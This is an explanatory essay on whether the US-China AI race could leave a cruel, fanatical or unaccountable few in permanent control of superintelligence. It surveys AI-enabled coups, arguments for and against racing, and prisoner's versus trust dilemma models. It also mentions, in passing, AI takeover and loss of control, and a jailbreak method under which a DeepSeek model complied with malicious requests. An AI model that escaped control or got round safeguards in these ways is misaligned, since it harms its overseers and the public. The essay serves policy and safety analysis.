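# Malevolent actors and the AI race: could competition hand control to a harmful few?

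## What the concern is and what has to be true for it

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work, and both governments care who builds it first. The concern is that this competition could leave a few cruel, fanatical or ruthless people in control of such a system. They could then impose their own aims against most people's wishes, possibly permanently.

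Five things have to be true together for this to happen:

1. Several parties race to build the most capable AI.
2. One of them gains a lead large enough to overpower all the others.
3. The AI does what the people in charge of it want.
4. Those people are few, and they are harmful or become so.
5. Their control lasts.

Any of these can fail. What follows then differs from case to case, and it is not always good news.

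### The five conditions one at a time

An AI race is competition in which developers or states speed up their AI work because they want, or fear, the results of someone finishing first. Such a race needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that nobody runs a GDP race, because economic growth has no end point that settles who won. They put the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, or at any other system that would let its owner dominate everyone else. They also define a racer as one that avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its rivals.

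Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racer's reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. A side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), so both sides race and get 2 when they could have had 3. They reject this model, mainly because it understates the risks a racer brings on itself.

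Without a race, the pressure to hurry goes away, but a lone developer, or a head of government with no serious rival, could still use AI to seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that a sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety. But it says competition could become fiercer on the way to such a monopoly, because everyone can see how much is at stake for the loser.

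The lead in the second condition is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group notes on the book, gives his definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A few months' head start in ordinary software doesn't provide that kind of advantage. AI might be different because it could lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the triple risk of an AI race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A small lead could become a very large one during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

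The faster capability grows, the more a lead of a few months matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. The leader is 10 per cent more capable if capability grows by 10 per cent a quarter, but ten times as capable if it grows tenfold. A runner-up could therefore be well into its own intelligence explosion and still be hopelessly outmatched when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace's notes take this possibility from Bostrom. Whether growth will ever be that fast is disputed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace published with her notes, thought a jump of the necessary size conceivable but unlikely.

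If nobody gains a decisive advantage, power stays divided, so no single tyrant can rule everybody, but smaller tyrannies are still possible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a future in which fanatics permanently hold a small share of the world, or eventually of space, and use AI to crush any opposition inside it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that believing a rival is about to pull ahead could make states quicker to attack in a crisis, even if that belief is wrong.

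The third condition is intent alignment, which means that the AI reliably does what the people in charge of it want, whether good or bad. Much of AI safety research aims at this, but it offers no protection if the wrong people are in charge. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts it, "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". If the AI obeys nobody, it wins instead of the malevolent actor, and in the phrase of Rendall and colleagues it "might itself become the hierarch".

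Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, partly because humans can be sadistic or vengeful. The note expresses low confidence in this view, and it extrapolates from the good behaviour of current AI systems, which may not carry over to later ones. It seems more certain that making AI obedient reduces the danger from the AI itself but makes it a more dependable weapon for whoever controls it. 80,000 Hours points out that doubt about alignment could deter some people from trying to seize power, because the AI might turn on them.

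The fourth condition concerns how many people are in control as well as what they are like. Grace's notes distinguish the size of a project from the size of the group that controls it, since thousands of engineers may build a system that three people direct. If control is widely shared and courts, boards or voters can say no, one cruel person meets resistance. Good character at the start is not enough when only a few people are in control. 80,000 Hours points out that rulers whose power is secure have no incentive to keep serving anyone else and face no consequences for breaking their promises. Most people could also end up powerless with nobody in control, malevolent or otherwise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI gradually replacing human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, until voting and consumer choice lose their influence.

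The last condition is that control must be permanent. Value lock-in means that one set of aims governs the future and can no longer be changed. Tyrannies have so far ended because the tyrant died, the army or the public turned, or a foreign power invaded. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and then an invasion removed them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list ways in which AI could prevent such endings. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and officials who might mount a coup. Automation could leave the population with no labour to withhold. A self-reinforcing lead could keep foreign rivals too weak to intervene, and AI systems could continue to pursue a ruler's values after the ruler's death. If control does not last, the result is a catastrophe like those of past tyrannies, terrible for those who live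 through it but possible to recover from.

All five conditions must hold, so the overall probability is the product of each one's probability given those before it. If each of these were 50 per cent, the result would be about 3 per cent. Nobody has good grounds for choosing 50 per cent, and the conditions affect one another. For example, a lead that can overpower everyone also makes control easier to keep. Published estimates tend to cover only some of the conditions. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future, but it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment succeeds. The figure also includes kind rulers as well as cruel ones.

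### Four kinds of bad winner

"Harmful" can describe quite different people, and an obedient superintelligence would do quite different things for them.

Some of the harmful few would be malevolent. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses the word for people with clear signs of at least some strongly elevated traits from what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (inflated self-importance and a hunger for admiration), psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). These traits come in degrees, so flattering the boss or enjoying a political opponent's harmless mishap does not make someone malevolent.

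Ideological fanatics combine absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a readiness to use any means. They are not necessarily cruel by temperament, and many would die for their cause, whereas malevolent people generally look after themselves. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the serial killer Ted Bundy as malevolent but not ideological, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao as both malevolent and fanatical. The combination is the most worrying because, according to the paper, a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might cause suffering orders of magnitude greater than a flawed ruler who was neither. This is a judgement based on history and psychology, and nobody has a way to measure the difference.

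A merely selfish winner wants power and wealth and does not care much what happens to anyone else. Superintelligence might make this outcome less harmful. Dictators torture dissidents partly to stay in office, and Forethought observes that a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth has less to gain from mistreating people. Selfish rulers might leave the rest of humanity comfortable, but they might equally take whatever they wanted when other people's interests got in their way.

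The well-meaning but unaccountable winner is the hardest to recognise as a danger. The head of an AI company might take power reluctantly, convinced that a rival's unsafe system would otherwise kill everyone. This person might rule kindly, but nobody could correct their mistakes. 80,000 Hours illustrates the risk by asking readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. Good intentions also don't reliably survive decades without any check, so this winner can become the selfish one.

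### What "broadly reasonable majority" means

The people who lose in all these cases are what one might call the broadly reasonable majority, meaning the large part of humanity that, despite its disagreements, rejects mass cruelty and accepts living alongside people with other values. A devout villager and an atheist engineer who would vote against each other on everything can both belong to it, because neither wants the other to end up in a camp. A majority vote is different because it counts opinions on one question, in one electorate, on one day, and it can put a cruel leader into office or let fifty-one per cent persecute the other forty-nine.

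*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that perhaps 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population are fanatics. The figure is rough because it depends on survey answers and on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic.

A winner can displace this majority by acting against its wishes, or by giving it much of what it wants while taking away its say. Stead and Hobbs count both as extreme concentration of power. Their definition requires that AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, that this severely disempowers most people, and that the arrangement becomes entrenched. It doesn't require cruelty, so it covers a generous autocrat as well as a sadistic one. People who care only about welfare may find that too broad, but it will seem about right to anyone who values self-government in itself.

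### Where the idea came from

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether a single project would get to "dictate the future". He called a world with one supreme decision-making agency a singleton. He thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to create a singleton than a human group with the same advantage. He allowed for a human tyrant but did not focus on that case.

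Althaus and Baumann focused on the person in charge, asking readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AGI and the ability to upload his mind to a computer, so that he would never have to die. They also argued that malevolent leaders take more risks, and so would be more likely to ignore warning signs in an AI project and to worsen arms races. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase such broad risks "fairly weak", and it consists largely of personality studies and biographies of dictators.

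How a few people could use AI to seize power became a subject of its own in 2025. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) started from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on AI in place of those helpers. Davidson and colleagues named three things that make such a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities. In their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they suggest that someone who wants to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first and expand from there. They had no AI-enabled coup to study, so their argument relies on older coups and on scenarios.

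### The contenders, and four views of the danger

As of December 2026, the leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, and Chinese developers are close enough that no company's lead looks unbeatable. The US and Chinese governments stand behind these developers. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote as part of an American narrative that a race is already under way. They judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

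People who take the danger seriously disagree about where to intervene. Some think better actors must win the race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree and argue that racing creates the danger, for the likely winner as much as for anyone else. Davidson and colleagues locate the threat inside the leading companies and governments, so an American victory would not remove it if an American executive or president then seized power. Althaus and Baumann think the character of whoever ends up in charge matters most, whatever their country.

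Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether competition makes developers less careful or fear of disaster restrains them, whether a lead of months can become lasting control, and how likely the winner is to be malevolent rather than just selfish or mistaken. Some of it is about what the reasonable majority wants and how much it would give up to keep its say. The views also differ on remedies, since a measure against one usurper can help another. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make a power grab by an executive harder but one by an official easier.

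## The view that better actors must win the race first

People who want better actors to win the AI race mostly agree that the race is dangerous. But they think somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon whatever anyone else does, so they care most about who gets there first and by how much. They usually consider democracies the better actors, as opposed to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Some people in the industry apply the same reasoning to companies and argue that careful developers should lead.

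### The argument

In outline, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, and no country or company can prevent this by abstaining.
2. Whoever leads will have enormous power over everyone else and will set the rules for the technology.
3. An autocracy with the lead could make repression permanent at home and impose its will abroad.
4. So democracies should lead, and by a wide margin, because a narrow one leaves no time for safety work.

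Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so almost as quickly. He also thinks that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade or force them to stop.

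He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. In a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he imagined 100 million of them, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on drone manufacture, and so on. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

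Amodei lists ways in which AI could do the work of an autocrat's human helpers. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A surveillance system could read everybody's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. A personal AI assistant could spend years nudging its user towards loyalty. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. AI might find the submarines that carry them, or a conqueror might rely on propaganda and surveillance and never give its victims a clear moment to retaliate.

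Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put much of this in military terms in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. His main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. His argument depends on progress being that fast, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how much friction would slow it down. Building a million units of a new weapon, for example, takes much longer than designing it.

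The case for a wide lead is easier to check. Suppose a developer wants to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems, a delay Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary. If it has a two-year lead, it will still be 18 months ahead when it resumes, but if it leads by only two months, pausing would leave it four months behind, so it probably won't pause. Amodei likewise describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

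This is probably the most persuasive part of the argument, but it only works if the leader actually gives up some of its lead. A company whose American rivals are two months behind is under much the same pressure wherever China is in the race. Amodei recognises this and wants industry standards and regulation to restrain the race between companies inside democracies. He also complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures of this kind.

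Aschenbrenner preferred democracies because, he said, he didn't know what the right values are, and so he trusted systems that allow experiments, competition and the correction of mistakes. His argument was not that Americans have better values. The broadly reasonable majority could accept something close to this standard, but an elected government could fail it by using its lead to make itself impossible to remove.

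### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The most detailed recent version of this view is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for the competition between the United States and China by then.

In the good scenario, the US government has tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips, stopped most smuggling, and made it harder for Chinese developers to copy American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The most capable models all belong to a few American companies, and most of the world relies on their products. Democracies write the rules, and Washington has enough leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on safety.

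In the bad scenario, the US government has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster in its economy and army. Its hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, offering models that are slightly worse but cheaper, and the CCP gains influence over those markets.

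Anthropic bases its confidence in the good scenario on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. It cites an outside analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so the full American advantage is larger. Another estimate in the paper is that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Aschenbrenner was more worried in 2024, when he saw a reasonable chance that China would mass-produce good enough chips within a few years.

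Anthropic cites estimates that American models were only "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, despite the large gap in chips. It says Chinese developers stayed this close by cheating. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the export rules cover selling chips but not renting time on them. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect American models' answers, and train their own models on those answers.

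The evidence for smuggling and offshore training is fairly good, since it includes criminal charges and press reports as well as Anthropic's claims. It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic sells some of the models that were allegedly distilled, and its recommendations would hold back its competitors. Chinese models may instead be good because researchers there have learned to get more from less compute. Anthropic says such improvements haven't made up for the shortage, and that finding them takes a lot of compute. If it is right, closing the gaps could produce a lead of one to two years, but the lead would be smaller if Chinese researchers' ingenuity matters more.

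If the worry is a harmful few taking control, it is odd that the good scenario puts a handful of companies in one country far ahead of everyone else and pulling further away. Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage in the bad scenario, because two rivals are nearly level. Anthropic prefers the wide lead because it thinks level rivals would skimp on safety tests and their governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei also points out that a balance of power would not rule out smaller tyrannies. But the paper's three recommendations are to close the gaps in chip controls, deter copying, and promote exports of American AI. None of them would restrain an American president or executive who wanted to misuse the lead.

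Much of the US government shares the goal of winning the race. Anthropic notes that three successive administrations have restricted chip sales to China, that the White House science office has issued a memo on distillation, and that a House committee unanimously passed a bill against it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack". But people who want America to win disagree about what winning means. Some argue that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading its technology. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

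### Would a repressive government try to rule the world?

Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the CCP's intentions. Most of his evidence against it concerned its conduct at home, such as the detention of a million Uyghurs, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms, and mass surveillance. He also mentioned its threats against Taiwan and its wish for a world order centred on China. The domestic record is good evidence that the CCP would use AI to repress the people it already governs, and the threats against Taiwan show that it might use force over territory it claims. Both fall far short of conquering the world, and a China-centred order could mean anything from trade rules that favour China to something much worse.

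Anthropic also says that the CCP hacks foreign governments and companies, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. Both harm people outside China, but a government can do both without wanting to rule those people.

One could reply that power matters more than intentions. If superintelligence lets its owner overrule everyone, the rest of the world depends on that owner's goodwill, and a government that wanted only Taiwan in 2026 might want more once nobody could stop it. This is reasonable, but it applies to every possible owner. Aschenbrenner himself thought anyone would struggle to resist crushing dissent and locking in a grand plan for humanity.

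Amodei takes this further than most people who share his view of China. In his January essay, he ranks possible usurpers by their access to AI, political power and history of repression. The CCP comes first and democracies with advanced AI second, because AI takes so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards against turning its army on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, and AI companies fourth. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In June he suggested that courts or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the law should ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans.

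Even a complete American victory might not help the people most at risk from the CCP. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once an American win was clear. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. The deal would protect people outside China, but it would leave more than a billion people under a government that might still acquire enough AI to make its rule permanent.

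In his June essay, Amodei proposes a more ambitious plan, in which democracies would form a coalition to share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. He hopes the benefits would eventually attract the whole world. In January he also supported democracies using their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

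From Beijing, this must look like a plan to end CCP rule. A Chinese official could follow the four steps above with the countries swapped: AI is coming anyway, whoever leads will set the rules, the Americans would use their lead to bring down China's government, so China must get there first. If democracy is better than one-party rule, as the reasonable majority has good grounds to think, the official's conclusion would be worse than Amodei's, but the official would be just as likely to act on it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

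### Should careful companies stay at the frontier?

The same problem arises between companies. Suppose five developers each believe they would handle superintelligence better than the other four, and each concludes that it should stay at the frontier. At most one of those beliefs is true, but all five companies race and can say they are doing it for safety. A company therefore needs stronger grounds for racing than its own belief that it would do better.

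Anthropic could point to money it has given up. Amodei says the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. He says some other companies have adopted similar filters, which is the sort of influence a careful developer at the frontier is supposed to have. But nothing obliges any of these companies to keep the filters, and he worries that they will drop them to save money.

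Outside assessments give the claim some support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and led in five of six categories. xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) all failed. Since xAI finished seventh, two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, must have finished above xAI and Mistral. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

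Anthropic has evidence for its view. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. So the average American developer may well be more careful than the average Chinese one. But that offers little reassurance if xAI wins. The view that democracies should lead doesn't specify which of their companies should.

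*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, rejects the idea that Anthropic is the careful option. Organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, it accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and reported that the share sale raised a record sum of over $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

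*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei had already addressed some of the charges in his June essay. He wrote that it was unsafe to entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies, and he called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for government power to block dangerous releases. On safety pledges, he argued that rigid rules written in advance can lead a company to spend most of its effort on things that hardly matter. On lobbying, he pointed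 to state transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois.

The lobbying record is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would be better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's defence of flexible rules is reasonable for the details of a safety test but weaker for a promise to pause, because a company is most likely to want to drop that promise when keeping it would be expensive. He also cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and influenced by investors.

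Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the available options and still not good enough. That would explain how Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, could sign the statement a few months after his own institute had put Anthropic at the top of its index. But being the best option is a reason to stay in the race only if the others would continue without you. In January, Amodei was sure they would, and called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk of human extinction, the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. If the companies meant what they said, each has less reason to believe that stopping would hand the lead to somebody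 worse. The CCP had made no such call, so the argument about China is harder to answer in this way.

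## The view that racing itself brings the danger nearer

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer the argument about China by accepting most of what the racers believe and arguing that racing would still be a mistake. They start from two of the racers' beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would let the first state to build it overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Rejecting either belief removes much of the reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that even those who accept both should expect a race to bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country.

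Rendall and colleagues drew up a similar list in October 2026, but they began with the simpler risk that the country starting the race might lose it. An American sprint could make a Chinese victory more likely if it provokes China into a crash programme that it would not otherwise have begun.

### What a race could do to the winner

If the United States were a year away from a superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear weapons, China's leaders might attack American data centres and chip factories while they still could. They might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States would not answer a limited strike with a nuclear one.

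Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China's leaders might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they would not be racing to build it. Washington might hide its progress, but a project that large uses too much electricity and equipment to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

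Supporters of racing have a fair reply to the first of these. China's leaders might want better AI for ordinary economic reasons, and stay close behind without believing that anyone is about to become unbeatable. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues worry more about miscalculation. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win a war. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

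China would have less need to bomb American data centres if it could steal what was in them. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and AI companies are probably easier targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which these companies reach level two or three. Only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state. A cruel or fanatical government with enough chips could therefore let somebody else win the race and then steal the resulting AI.

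Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it stopped obeying them. They also think a decisive lead requires very fast progress, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. But fast progress leaves the least time to check that the methods of control still work.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Developers could make up some of that loss by using AI to speed up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue, more persuasively, that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous,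 and that a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from finding out that it is.

The power that attracts racers also threatens democracy, because a company, project leader or security agency that controlled an AI able to defeat China could also defeat its opponents at home. A race makes this worse because people would build the system quickly and secretly, leaving legislators and the public little chance to decide who should control it. Supporters of racing can reply that an American project would at least begin in a country with courts and elections. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States remained democratic, but they doubt that it would.

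### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Racers usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race make the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. The tables show payoffs to the United States, and China's are the mirror image. The first table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the racers' view, and the second uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

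Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3 | 0 |
| US races | 4 | 2 |

Trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

In the second table, racing while China holds back reduces the American payoff from 10 to 2, because the United States would be taking enormous risks to beat a rival that wasn't competing. If China races, the United States does slightly better by racing too (1 against 0). Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

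If *p* is the probability that China holds back, then for Washington holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 86 per cent. So someone who thinks that losing to China would be a catastrophe can accept that this is a trust dilemma and still want to race.

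Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. They would then build it, but not if inspections reduced the 20 per cent to 5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one game to the other in steps. They start with the racers' payoffs and change one number at a time:

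| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The third row is the most revealing, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last change produces a trust dilemma, and it assumes governments would benefit from cooperating, for example through shared safety research and rules they can check and enforce. If they merely promised not to race, mutual restraint might still be worth only 3.

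Not all specialists on China accept the trust dilemma. Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the prisoner's dilemma real but doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage. If he is right about the advantage, losing would be less terrible than racers fear, and winning would be worth less. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that the two countries could race for years and end up in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off.

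### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the Chinese government does not talk in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and that many leading models are open-weight. A government that thought it was in a race for world domination would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models.

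Reporting on Chinese policy mostly supports this. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials concentrate on getting AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to apply the technology to manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Still, Sheehan told Thompson that AI is by far the technology the leadership cares about most.

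The evidence on the other side is mainly about companies. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence in 2025. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on AI that improves itself. By November, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

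So the claim that China isn't racing is more convincing about the government than about the country's leading developers, and less convincing than it was in 2025. It is also unclear how much of the government's restraint is voluntary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. If Chinese companies put less into superintelligence because they lack chips, more chips could draw them into the race. If the reason is that Beijing has other goals, an American sprint might change those goals.

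Chinese companies could also affect the race without trying to lead it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard work on safety to the Americans and build on it. A fast follower a few months behind would leave the United States little time to pause, even if nobody in Beijing wanted to rule the world.

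Some people in China also seem to worry about losing control of AI. In an interview published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that safety should be the top priority. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Four days later, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails", but neither government has given much detail about them. Still, a trust dilemma requires both sides to understand that a race is dangerous, and some people close to power in Beijing evidently understand this.

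### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, Germany, which turned out to be much further behind than anyone in Washington knew.

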